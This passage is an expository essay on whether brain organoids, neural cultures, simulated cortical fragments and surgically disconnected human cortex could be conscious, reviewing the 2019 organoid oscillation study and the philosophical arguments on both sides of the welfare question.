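# Brain organoids, Pong-playing neurons and the welfare of simulated brain fragments

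## Neural tissue in a dish, simulated brain fragments and the question they share

Neural organoids are three-dimensional clusters of neural cells, grown from stem cells, that reproduce some features of a developing brain region. A cortical organoid models the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neural cultures are neurons grown in a dish, usually as a flat layer. Researchers use both mainly to study development and disease, but both have also set off arguments about consciousness. The arguments arose because some organoids produce electrical activity resembling the EEG of premature infants, and because in 2022 researchers trained a flat culture, DishBrain, to play the video game Pong.

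Simulated brain fragments, a third kind of object, raise the same worry but contain no living tissue. They are programs that computational neuroscientists write to model part of a nervous system, such as a circuit or a slice of cortex, and run without the rest of the brain. Like the tissue, they can be isolated or connected to a real or virtual environment. People disagree about whether any of these objects could have experiences, and whether connecting them to an environment makes that more likely.

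### Organoids, flat cultures and electrodes

To make an organoid, researchers usually start from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to an early state from which they can become almost any type of cell. Chemical signals direct these cells to form neural tissue. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that the cells then mostly arrange themselves. Unguided methods let several brain regions form side by side. Guided methods add signals that produce a single region, and researchers can then fuse organoids of different regions into an assembloid, in which the regions grow connections to one another.

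Organoids are still far from being brains. A human brain has close to 86 billion neurons and nearly 2,000 types of cell, as Sergiu Paşca, who builds organoids at Stanford University, told Carroll (2026) in *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids*. Wood and colleagues put current organoids at tens of millions of neurons, more than a cockroach has and fewer than a mouse has, in a lump no bigger than the nail of a little finger. An organoid has no two-sided cortex with lobes, no cerebellum and no hippocampus. Its cells also do not settle into a reproducible layout, which *Recreating the human brain* gives as one reason for building assembloids. Most organoids also lack blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients fail to reach the middle and the cells there die, as The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) describes.

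Some of these limits are easing. Laboratories can now include cell types that early organoids lacked, such as microglia, the brain's immune cells. Cottier reports in *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* that organoids can also survive for years. An argument against organoid consciousness that rests only on size or missing cell types may therefore not hold for long. But an organoid also receives no signals from eyes or ears and moves no muscles, and growing it for longer does not change that.

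A flat culture lacks even the partial structure of an organoid. Technicians separate the cells and spread them over a surface, where they form new connections that don't follow the layers they would have occupied in a brain. The culture is thin enough that nutrients reach every cell without blood vessels. In many experiments the surface is a multielectrode array, a chip with many small electrodes that record from and stimulate the neurons growing on it. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that the apparatus has to control temperature, supply nutrients, exchange gases and remove waste, and even then a culture lasts months at most. The CL-1, a commercial system that the company Cortical Labs developed from DishBrain, has 59 electrodes, whereas a human optic nerve has about a million fibres.

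Cultured neurons fire with or without stimulation. Schottlender and colleagues list spontaneous activity among the basic properties of cultures, along with bursts in which much of the population fires together. Electrical activity alone therefore doesn't distinguish a culture that is responding to something from one that is merely alive.

### Why emulation begins with fragments

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed simulation of an entire brain, detailed enough to reproduce its function. The roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary is by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*. They describe a system by one rule for updating its state and another for reading out its output:

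x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the state, I is the input and O is the output. A model is a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs. It is also an emulation if its update rule f matches the original's, so that it produces those outputs for the same reasons.

Sandberg and Bostrom place partial emulations, such as those of a retina, an invertebrate ganglion or a circuit in the visual cortex, before emulations of whole animals. One reason is that nobody knows how detailed the model must be. Emulation is feasible only if there is a level of detail below which small-scale events stop mattering, and researchers can look for that level by modelling one small system at several resolutions and comparing each version with the original. The retina appealed to Sandberg and Bostrom partly because it is accessible and fairly well understood. For many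 other parts of the brain, nobody has characterised the inputs and outputs well enough to know what a correct model would do.

Data are scarce too. By 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped down to its synapses was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* notes that models with all the neurons exist for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, but that mouse models cover only regions of the brain. One such model, presented in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, covers the whole mouse cortex, neuron by neuron, in a resting state.

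Cutting a piece out of a brain severs its connections to the rest, whether the piece is tissue in a dish or a simulation, and modellers have to replace the missing signals. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and injected noise into the cells to compensate for the absent synapses. To imitate the movement of a whisker, they injected current into the neurons that carry signals from the thalamus, the brain's relay station for the senses.

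Neither survey covers what a fragment might experience. Sandberg and Bostrom define a "mind emulation" as an emulation that produces subjective mental states, but set that criterion aside as too hard to work with. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness and ethics. That is reasonable in an engineering document, but the question remains open as the fragments get larger.

### Experience, feeling and precaution

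A system has phenomenal consciousness if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and this felt goodness or badness is called valence. A creature that saw a uniform grey and felt nothing about it either way would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient. The DishBrain team used "sentient" in a weaker sense, to mean responsive to sensory impressions. A welfare concern is a reason to take precautions for a system's own sake because it might be sentient.

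The possibility that a fragment is conscious is reason enough to take some care, because no accepted test can show whether something that cannot speak or move is conscious. If researchers waited for proof, any suffering the tissue or program was capable of would continue in the meantime. Unnecessary precautions would also waste only some time and money, while failing to protect a fragment that suffers does real harm, and may do it many times over, since cultures grow in batches and programs are easy to copy.

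Wood and colleagues go further and place the burden of proof on the sceptic. Their best argument is that an organoid is useful as a model to the extent that it develops as a brain does, and developing brains produce consciousness, so it is awkward for researchers to promote organoids on the strength of this resemblance while ruling out consciousness. The same argument applies to emulation, whose stated aim is to reproduce a brain's causal dynamics.

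Still, shifting the burden of proof would also require precautions for liver organoids and weather models, since nobody can prove that they feel nothing. Nobody takes such precautions, and a welfare concern needs some positive reason to single out this system. Wood and colleagues concede that mature organoid networks might be "empty houses", which function like conscious networks but contain no experience. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, sees no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception in organoids that would call for stricter review.

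Simulated fragments also raise the question of whether a computer program can have experiences at all. Sandberg and Bostrom's mind emulation depends on multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Someone who rejects this thesis can stop worrying about the welfare of simulated fragments, but not about that of neural tissue in a dish.

### Degrees of coupling

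A connection to a world is one candidate for the positive reason. Fragments differ considerably in how connected they are, and a single simulated patch of cortex can illustrate the range. Potjans and Diesmann published the model of this patch in 2014. It represents about one square millimetre of sensory cortex and, according to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), has 77,169 neurons and roughly 300 million synapses. Each simple neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and passes a spike to its targets.

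The patch is connected to nothing, so it shows only spontaneous activity, much like an organoid in an incubator. Background stimulation, either a constant current or randomly timed spikes, replaces input from the rest of the brain and keeps the patch active, but carries no information. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) count about 2.47 million spikes in ten seconds of model time, or some three per neuron per second, in the irregular pattern typical of living cortex. The fastest hardware in their review runs the patch at twenty times real-time speed, so a day of activity takes a little over an hour. If the patch were conscious, such simulations could soon produce a large amount of experience.

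Now suppose that a programmer adds a ball bouncing around a virtual court. The program divides the height of the court into eight bands and feeds extra current to one of eight groups of neurons, depending on which band the ball is in. The patch's activity begins to vary with the ball's position, but the neurons do not affect the ball's path. This is called an open loop because the fragment's input does not depend on its output. A published example is the Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex, which can receive movies through a simulated thalamus.

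A closed loop, or sensorimotor loop, needs only a few more lines of code. The program counts spikes in two more groups of neurons and moves a paddle up or down depending on which group fired more. The paddle deflects the ball, so the patch's output changes the environment and therefore its next input. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, I now depends on earlier values of O, while f, the rule that governs the neurons, is unchanged. Thin embodiment means having only such a loop, with a real or virtual environment.

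So far, a miss is treated like any other event. Contingent feedback is stimulation that depends on whether the last action succeeded or failed, such as a regular pulse after a hit and a burst of noise after a miss. DishBrain used a closed loop with success and failure signals of this kind. In its benchmark form, the patch has fixed synapse strengths, so it would need a rule for changing them to get better at the game.

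The last degree, full embodiment, means having a body whose internal condition the nervous system must regulate to survive. An animal's nervous system has to keep temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within limits, or the animal dies. The programmer could give the patch an energy counter that drains with every movement of the paddle, refills with every hit and stops the program at zero. It is far from obvious that this would amount to a body, since the counter might be only a number labelled "energy".

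These degrees put the cases in order, but concern doesn't necessarily rise from one degree to the next. An isolated organoid, which consists of living human neurons, may well warrant more concern than 77,169 simple equations that control a paddle.

### What a loop might add

Suppose the patch has been running alone and someone connects it to the paddle. Whether this matters for the patch's welfare depends on whether a feedback loop is necessary for experience, sufficient for it, or only evidence of it. People arguing about organoids and cultures often switch between these three claims.

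Many sceptics about organoid consciousness think consciousness requires interaction. Wood and colleagues report that the absence of input, output and interaction has been treated in the debate as a "fatal flaw" in the case for organoid consciousness. If the sceptics are right, an isolated fragment gives no cause for concern however brain-like its rhythms are, and first connecting it to a game is a morally serious step. But a brain might need interaction to develop the right circuits and then not need it from moment to moment. Dreams suggest this, since a sleeping person has vivid experiences with very little input or output.

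A simulation allows a sharper test of the moment-to-moment claim. A programmer can record every input that the patch receives during a game, start a copy from the same state with the same random numbers, and feed it the recording. The copy has no influence on the ball, so its loop is open, yet its neurons fire exactly as the first patch's did. Anyone who thinks the loop itself is necessary for experience has to accept that one run could involve experience and the other not, even though the neurons behave identically. A defender can reply that the runs differ in a way that matters, because different firing would have changed the ball's path in the first run but not in the second. Theories of consciousness differ on whether this kind of reply succeeds.

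It is hard to believe that thin embodiment is sufficient, because a thermostat has it. The thermostat's output warms the room, and the room's temperature is its next input. More plausible versions of the claim also require goal-directed behaviour or a body that the system has to keep alive, so the higher degrees of coupling need separate treatment.

The remaining possibility is that a loop neither produces experience nor is required for it, but lets a fragment display abilities that observers could otherwise only guess at, such as learning from a miss. An isolated fragment's failure to show such abilities would then be weak evidence against experience, while success at a game would be some evidence for it, though part of that success may be due to the engineers who chose which neurons moved the paddle. On this view, connecting the fragment changes what people can find out about it but need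 not change what it experiences, if it experiences anything. Modellers have a separate reason to make the connection. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend embodiment, in which a brain model controls a simulated or robotic body, to check whether the model's behaviour matches the animal's.

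## Cortical organoids with oscillations like those of premature infants

People on both sides of the argument over organoid consciousness cite an experiment by Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), reported in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network*. The team wanted to know whether the electrical activity of the early human brain develops by itself, following a genetic programme. Nobody can record from the intact brain of a living human embryo, so most of what researchers knew came from rodents. Cortical organoids are grown from human cells and have no connection to the outside world, so any pattern of activity that develops in them has to come from the cells themselves.

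### Ten months of recordings

The team, which included Alysson Muotri of the University of California, San Diego, started with induced pluripotent stem cells. For the first week and a half, two chemicals directed the cells to become cortical tissue, while a rotating plate kept them afloat so that they clumped into balls. Growth factors then made the precursor cells multiply, and other factors helped them mature. From about the fifth week, the organoids needed only fresh medium every few days. At six weeks, the team put two or three organoids into each of eight wells on a multielectrode array, with 64 electrodes per well, each 30 micrometres across. They recorded four minutes of activity once a week from the eighth week until about the tenth month.

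At one month, more than 70% of the organoids' cells were progenitors, the dividing cells that later give rise to neurons. By three to six months, most were either glia, the brain's supporting cells, or excitatory neurons, which release glutamate and make other neurons more likely to fire. Inhibitory neurons, which release GABA and make other neurons less likely to fire, appeared mainly between six and ten months and grew to about 15% of all neurons.

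The electrodes picked up spikes and the local field potential, a slower voltage that sums the currents of many nearby synapses. At two months the tissue was silent most of the time, but about every 20 seconds much of the network fired together in a burst with a single peak. From the fourth month a second peak followed the first after 300 to 500 milliseconds, and by the sixth month a typical burst contained a series of peaks at two or three per second. A faster rhythm like this within slowly recurring bursts is called a nested oscillation. Neurospheres, which are simpler balls of neural cells, did not produce nested oscillations, so growing neurons in a ball is not enough to produce them.

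After that the activity became less regular. The team measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between bursts divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular bursts and about 1 for bursts that occur independently at random. In the organoids it rose from nearly 0 at two months to nearly 1 at ten. Trujillo and colleagues interpret this as growing complexity, but they admit they don't know its biological basis. Small differences between organoids at the start, or in how they sat on the electrodes, may have contributed.

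They also found that very fast activity, above 100 cycles per second, rose and fell in step with the slow wave during bursts. Some neuroscientists think this kind of coupling helps groups of neurons in the brain coordinate. The team did not assign a function to the coupling they found.

At six months the researchers added drugs that act on particular receptors. Tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing, silenced the organoids. Blocking glutamate receptors ended the synchronised bursts, as did two drugs that strengthen inhibition by activating GABA receptors. Bicuculline, which blocks a GABA receptor, made bursts more frequent and left their first peak as high as before, but it eliminated the later peaks and with them the rhythm of two per second. So excitation starts a burst, and inhibition turns it into an oscillation. The drugs' effects are good evidence that the oscillation came from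 working synapses rather than a recording artefact.

### Dating an organoid with a model trained on infants

The organoids' long silences and short bursts resemble the voltages that an EEG records through electrodes on a premature infant's scalp. The infant's EEG has quiet stretches broken by large oscillating bursts that last a few seconds, a pattern clinicians call *tracé discontinu*. The fully quiet stretches disappear as infants reach term, and healthy adults don't normally have them.

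To make the comparison quantitative, Trujillo and colleagues used a public dataset on 39 infants between 24 and 38 weeks of post-menstrual age, which is counted from the first day of the mother's last period. They report 101 recordings and 567 data points in their results section, but 567 recordings in their methods section. To protect patient confidentiality, the dataset omits the raw traces and instead gives 23 summary features for each entry. The team kept 12 of these and dropped features with no counterpart in an organoid, such as synchrony between the two hemispheres. Nine of the 12 describe the timing and duration of bursts, such as the number of bursts per hour and the length of the gaps between them. The other three measure the share of the signal's power in particular frequency bands.

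The model predicts age as a weighted sum of the features:

predicted age = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Here each x is a feature and each b is a weight. The team found the weights with a method called elastic net, which in its usual form minimises

Σ(true age − predicted age)² + λ₁Σ|b| + λ₂Σb²

The last two terms penalise large weights, so that the model relies less on chance patterns in a small sample. To choose the strength of the penalties, the team split the infants at random 200 times, each time holding back a quarter of them for checking. The team trained the model only on infant data, then fixed its weights and applied it to the same 12 features from the organoids.

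The model's age predictions were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks. After 25 weeks, the average prediction followed true age much more closely, though individual predictions still varied widely. Some of the early failure was to be expected, because the training data included no infants younger than 24 weeks and the model had to extrapolate. As controls, the team tried the model on flat cultures of stem-cell-derived neurons, cultured neurons from newborn mice and cultured cells from human fetal brains. Predicted age had no significant positive correlation with true age in any of these. The fetal cells are the most interesting control because they came from human brains.

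So the organoids shared something with the infants that other cultures lacked, but their individual features didn't all match. Bursts per hour rose with age in both groups, while the median length of a burst differed in value and trend. The prediction is a weighted sum, so errors in some features can cancel errors in others, and the model can predict the right age from the wrong combination of features. Eight wells of organoids are also a small sample.

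### What the resemblance is evidence of

An electrode on an infant's scalp and an electrode under an organoid measure different things. The scalp electrode sums activity from a large area of cortex, blurred by the skull and scalp, and its signal depends on the neurons' orientation. The electrode under the organoid touches the tissue and records nearby activity. Trujillo and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by relying mostly on burst timing, which the skull distorts least, and they repeated the analysis without the three frequency features. This makes the comparison fairer but less informative, because burst timing leaves out nearly everything about what the neurons are doing.

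The 12 features could match even if the infant's bursts carried signals between a brain and a body and the organoid's bursts carried nothing. The features are like phone bills, which can show that two offices make the same number of calls per hour, with the same pauses between them, but not whether the callers are discussing the same business, or any business at all.

Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, overstates the result by reporting that the software "found no significant differences" between the EEG patterns of preterm babies and those of organoids. The software only estimated ages, without testing for differences, and would have returned an age for any 12 numbers. Trujillo and colleagues disclaim functional equivalence with a neonatal or adult cortex. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a 2026 review,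 likewise describes such activity as immature and simplified.

In adults, slow waves and bursts are poor signs of consciousness. Large waves in the delta range, from one to four cycles per second, dominate the EEG in deep sleep, and the organoids' nested rhythm falls in the same range. Deep anaesthesia can produce burst suppression, in which bursts alternate with near-silence. People usually report little or nothing from these states. The rhythm alone therefore gives little reason to infer that organoids have experiences. This doesn't prove that they are unconscious, since an immature network and a sedated adult brain may produce similar rhythms for different reasons.

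Even a perfect match with the bursts of premature infants would be evidence that an organoid is conscious only if the infants are conscious and the bursts are related to their consciousness. Nobody knows when in development consciousness begins. Doctors also have other reasons to treat premature infants as able to suffer. Unlike organoids, which share only the bursts, the infants have bodies and working brainstems, and they react to a heel prick.

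### The case for taking organoid consciousness seriously

The better arguments on this side don't depend on the EEG comparison alone. Lavazza, who is mainly concerned with future organoids, thinks consciousness comes in degrees, so it might first appear in an organoid as simple sentience, such as a capacity for pain, long before anything like adult awareness. Organoids may not always lack contact with the world. Some have grown cells that respond to light, and others have sent nerve tracts into pieces of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. Pain doesn't always need the body part in which it seems to occur, since people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Lavazza concedes that phantom pain may depend on having once had the limb, which an organoid never did.

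Lavazza then asks what two leading theories of consciousness imply about organoids. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, which requires its parts to interact in a unified and varied way. The theory requires no body and no input, so an isolated organoid could in principle be conscious. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In a brain this depends on connections centimetres long, and an organoid is only millimetres across. Lavazza therefore thinks organoids are extremely unlikely to be conscious if the workspace theory is correct.

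Wood and colleagues, by contrast, think that organoids already have some widespread signalling and that it will bring them closer to satisfying the workspace theory as they mature. Lavazza's reading seems better for current organoids. A burst that sweeps through the tissue makes many neurons fire together, but the theory requires a particular piece of information to reach separate processes that can each use it, and nobody has found such processes in an organoid.

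Wood and colleagues place the burden of proof on the sceptic because scientists do little after the first steps, mostly supplying nutrients and removing obstacles. Sceptics therefore need a principled reason to expect that organoids will go on acquiring the brain's other functions but not this one. Wood and colleagues add that researchers once doubted whether human brain development could happen outside an embryo, and that organoids showed that it could.

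Wood and colleagues compare brain organoids with heart organoids, which start to beat once they are mature enough. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a single heart muscle cell can beat, whereas hardly anyone thinks that a single neuron is conscious. If consciousness depends on how neurons connect across a brain, then it depends on the feature that organoids reproduce worst. Wood and colleagues also restrict their argument to organoids with several brain regions, including assembloids, because organoids that model only one region may lack the integrated architecture that some theories require. Their argument therefore doesn't cover the cortical organoids whose oscillations resembled the EEGs of premature infants.

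According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Muotri, who helped to run the 2019 experiment, is among the few researchers who think that organoids may already be conscious in "their own way". The law professor Henry Greely, who has written widely on organoids, isn't worried yet, but would worry about an assembloid of 20 connected organoids, because it could be about the size of a mouse brain and mice almost certainly feel pain. However, such an assembloid would need more than the right number of cells to have a mouse's capacities.

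### The case against

In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue that precaution requires reasonable suspicion of consciousness, which exists when consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly share. Newborns, many animals and some patients with severe brain damage meet this standard. Being unable to rule consciousness out is not enough. Croxford and Bayne then give two arguments that organoids without sensory input or motor output do not meet this standard.

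In one argument, Croxford and Bayne propose that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has a history of living in a body and interacting with the world. They argue that even people who locate consciousness entirely inside the head should accept this. Most brain states aren't conscious. Those in dreamless sleep, deep sedation or an epileptic seizure, for example, don't seem to support experience. So even if experiences are brain states, an organoid needs the right kind to be conscious, and every brain known to have the right kind developed in a body. That development matters because signals from the body and the senses prune some connections and strengthen others. Croxford and Bayne give the example of people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting trouble seeing fine detail and shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. By contrast,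 people who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as the cataracts are gone, even decades later.

Croxford and Bayne can use this to answer the objection from dreams, because a dreaming brain has already had years of input and an organoid has had none.

The argument has two weak points. First, all known conscious brains have bodies partly because we can only tell that a brain is conscious if it has a body. Croxford and Bayne note that nobody has ever got behaviour suggesting consciousness from a disembodied brain, but a disembodied brain has no means of behaving. Second, the patients in the cataract example do see, though badly. If the example carries over, a lack of input might give an organoid impoverished experience rather than none. Croxford and Bayne could correctly reply that these patients always had a body and four other senses, but then we can learn little from the example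 about a brain that never had any of these.

The other argument is that conscious states represent things, as most theories of consciousness hold, and that a physical pattern represents something only if some system uses it as a representation. Seaweed on a beach might spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless a reader treats it as one. Croxford and Bayne doubt that anything in an organoid uses its activity this way. They consider whether an organoid's patterns might inherit meaning from the corresponding patterns in human brains, but argue that a 3D-printed copy of the brain's map of the body would represent nothing either.

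A printed copy is inert, however, whereas the neurons in an organoid constantly respond to one another, so someone could say that one group "uses" the signals of another. To rule this out, Croxford and Bayne would need to specify what kind of use turns a signal into a representation. They allow that organoids might one day acquire the capacity, but doubt that this could happen without input from a body or an environment.

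Croxford and Bayne also respond to the 2019 experiment directly. They say that nobody has shown that the bursts of premature infants are part of conscious activity, that the bursts may instead be groundwork for later cognitive development, and that the organoids were simple, single-region ones. Their points about the bursts and the organoids both seem right, and the latter agrees with the restriction that Wood and colleagues place on their own case. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that integrated information theory remains an exception, since it doesn't require embodiment. They reply that the theory also allows consciousness in thermostats, so a person who takes precautions for organoids because of it should take them for thermostats too. A supporter of the theory could answer that precautions should depend on how much consciousness a system is likely to have, and that a thermostat would have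 next to none.

*Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (Kosik, 2024) relies more on anatomy. Besides lacking the parts that other sceptics list, organoids don't reproduce the enlarged upper layers of the human cortex, where much of its local computation takes place, and their cells stop maturing early. Kosik objects to describing an organoid as equivalent to a brain of 20 weeks or more, because the way genes control the timing of development makes it hard to assign a small piece of tissue to any stage. This is also a reason for caution about the age model, which assigns an organoid a single age from its bursts.

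Kosik reviews the main theories of consciousness and finds that nearly all of them require well-organised brain anatomy. Higher-order theories, for example, hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents it in a further state, and they usually locate this process in large areas of cortex. Predictive processing theories hold that the brain keeps comparing its expectations with incoming signals, but an organoid has no clear anatomy for passing expectations down and errors up. Integrated information theory is a possible exception, though Kosik finds it a dubious one. Unlike an organoid, a fetal brain also receives blood from a beating heart and hunger signals from a gut, and it can sense the effects of its movements. Kosik calls the lack of a body a fatal flaw only for people who think cognition depends on embodiment, though others have repeated the phrase as a broader claim.

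Kosik accepts that organoids have some of the firing patterns that neuroscientists associate with encoding experience. He suggests that these patterns form a framework that is ready to encode experience but has not yet had any. Wood and colleagues reply that most of the anatomical gaps are temporary. But Kosik's title already includes the word "yet", and organoids still have these gaps now, even if engineers will close them in ten years. Their disagreement about anatomy is therefore mostly about how soon to worry. They disagree more deeply about whether an organoid with excellent anatomy and no body could be conscious.

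Some philosophers think an organoid could never be conscious, however closely its activity resembled a brain's. Matthew Owen, a philosopher of mind, discusses their view in an Undark interview, *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*. They hold that only a whole subject, such as a person or an animal, can be conscious, that it uses its brain to be so, and that an organoid is not a subject. On the rival account, consciousness is a certain pattern of neural activity, so an organoid with the right pattern would be conscious.

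The rival account reflects ordinary speech, since people say that Anna is in pain, not that her cortex is, but it can't settle the matter without an independent test of what counts as a subject. An organoid isn't literally part of anyone, since it grew separately from reprogrammed cells and was never inside a brain. A cutting that takes root is a plant, even though it resembles a part of another plant, and someone who thinks organoids could be conscious will likewise say that a conscious organoid would be a small subject in its own right. Owen has grown more doubtful about organoid consciousness but still considers the question important. He thinks people should worry far more about organoids than about AI, because organoids have more in common with brains, and far less about organoids than about human fetuses, because fetuses come from a process known to produce conscious subjects.

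Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, falls between the two camps. Experts agree that a brain-dead person is not sentient, and current organoids also lack a functioning brainstem, so scepticism about their sentience is appropriate. Yet Birch sees early warning signs that organoid research may create sentience in the near future. If sentience depends on the brainstem, a cortical organoid with impressive oscillations may be less worrying than a less impressive organoid of a deeper brain region.

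### Organoids that live for years

Several of the sceptics' points concern immaturity, but researchers have grown considerably more mature organoids since 2019. *Long-term maturation of human cortical organoids matches key early postnatal transitions* (2021) reported that cortical organoids reach stages that follow birth at 250 to 300 days, judging by their gene activity and chemical changes to their DNA. In August 2026 Paola Arlotta's group at Harvard published results from organoids that had lived much longer. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that they survived for nearly six years. They were still only about the size of a peppercorn, with more than a million cells each, according to Harvard University.

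The organoids aged at a human pace. Chemical tags build up on DNA fairly regularly as people grow older. Models trained on human tissue to estimate age from these tags gave approximately the real ages of the organoids. The cells also seemed to retain information about how far they had developed. When the researchers mixed precursor cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones, the older cells skipped early steps and within two weeks produced types of cell that normally appear at around two months.

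The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the long-lived organoids began to lose neuronal signals at about one year and continued to lose them. The team therefore grew another set in a medium with less glucose and a more natural balance of salts. At one year these organoids had more neurons and stronger network activity than those in the ordinary medium. They were still firing in bursts at two years, though the organoids that hold the record for age came from the first set.

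This answers part of Kosik's objection about stunted cells, since some cells do keep maturing without a body. It also counts somewhat against Croxford and Bayne, who stress how much development depends on input. But cells can reach a postnatal stage without forming a postnatal brain, and the organoids still have no blood vessels or large-scale architecture. Muotri also cautions that gene activity doesn't always reflect which proteins a cell makes. Arlotta told Cottier that it is "highly, highly, highly unlikely" that the organoids are even faintly conscious, but that researchers will need to reconsider as the tissue becomes more complex.

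The DNA models estimated the age of the long-lived organoids roughly correctly, even though their neurons were in decline. The EEG comparison could likewise date a piece of brain tissue correctly and reveal very little about whether its network works, let alone whether it has experiences.

### Simulated fragments with realistic rhythms

Modellers routinely compare the rhythms of their simulated brain fragments with recordings from real brains. If a simulated patch of cortex produced bursts like those of a premature infant, and the age model estimated its age at 32 weeks, this would be weaker evidence of consciousness than the same result from an organoid. The organoid's oscillations arose as its cells developed, without anyone designing them, so the resemblance suggests that similar biological mechanisms are at work. A modeller can adjust the strength of the simulated synapses until the bursts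 look right, and the resemblance then mainly reflects those adjustments.

The age model's estimate does not show whether the data came from neurons. The version without the frequency features uses only the times at which bursts begin and end, so a short program could get a plausible age by printing a list of such times with the right averages. A simulation that passes this test has matched a summary of a brain's output, which is less than a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense and much less than an emulation.

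A modeller could make the comparison stricter by simulating the drug experiments. If weakening the simulated inhibition removed the later peaks of each burst but kept the first, as bicuculline did in the organoids, the model would probably have the right mechanism for the rhythm. That would be a scientific success, but it would add little to the case for a welfare concern, because the organoids have the same mechanism and the case for their consciousness is still weak.

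In 2019 Elan Ohayon, Ann Lam and Paul Tsang used computer models of neural networks to look for activity that might indicate sentience. According to Lavazza, they concluded that organoid research was dangerously close to an ethical line and might already have crossed it. But if dynamics such as the organoids' oscillations are what matter, computer models that display them deserve the same suspicion. Anyone who worries only about the organoids must think that living cells matter too, and then the oscillations are only part of the reason for concern.

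Not all the arguments against organoid consciousness apply to simulations. Croxford and Bayne think an organoid lacks the right organisation because no body or environment ever shaped it. The same is true of a simulated patch of cortex whose builders connected the neurons at random, using average connection probabilities. It is less clearly true of a model that reproduces the wiring of a piece of mouse visual cortex, since that mouse had a body and used its eyes. If the wiring preserves the effects of that history, the simulated fragment has a kind of organisation that even a five-year-old organoid lacks, although the fragment itself has never been connected to anything. Living cortex can be in a similar position after surgeons disconnect it from the rest of a patient's brain, because it has a long history in a body but is no longer connected to one.

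## Human cortex surgically cut off from the senses and the body

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a large part of a patient's cortex and leave it alive inside the skull. The operation treats severe epilepsy, mostly in children. It is the closest thing researchers have to a test of what mature human cortex does without a sensorimotor loop.

### Why surgeons disconnect a hemisphere

The patients have frequent, drug-resistant seizures that start in one damaged hemisphere. Common causes are a stroke around the time of birth, a malformation, and Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that usually affects one side of the brain. Seizures spread along white matter, the bundles of fibres that link distant parts of the brain, so cutting these bundles confines the seizures to the damaged side. Surgeons can also remove the hemisphere (hemispherectomy). Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025)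 explain in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that surgeons now prefer to disconnect it because this causes fewer complications.

Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) describe the cuts in two boys in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*. The surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the hemispheres, and some smaller links. They also cut around the thalamus, through the internal capsule, which carries most of the signals between the cortex and the thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord. They left the long bundles within the hemisphere intact, so its areas remained connected. The blood vessels also stayed in place and kept the tissue alive.

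The isolation can be incomplete. In some patients the nerve tract for smell still reaches the disconnected cortex, and a few fibres may survive near the hypothalamus and the optic nerves.

Patients often do well with only one connected hemisphere. Both boys were weak on one side of the body and blind in half of their visual field, but they could walk, run and draw, and the older one attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. One connected hemisphere is clearly enough for a conscious life. Nobody can test the disconnected hemisphere by asking questions, because it receives no sound and controls no muscles.

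### Islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini call this possibility an "island of awareness", a stream of experience that receives no sensory input from the world or the body and cannot produce movement. In covert consciousness, by contrast, an unresponsive patient may still hear a doctor's instructions and follow them mentally. Bayne and colleagues consider three places where islands might exist.

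In 2019 researchers removed pigs' brains from their skulls up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Circulation and many cell functions returned for several hours, and some synapses were spontaneously active. The brains showed no EEG activity or other sign of coordinated activity. However, the solution contained a substance that inhibits neurons, so this result is weak evidence of what an undrugged brain would do. Earlier work on isolated guinea pig brains, without such drugs but at low temperature, found electrical responses that travelled through several successive synapses. A whole brain also keeps its thalamus and brainstem, which an isolated hemisphere loses.

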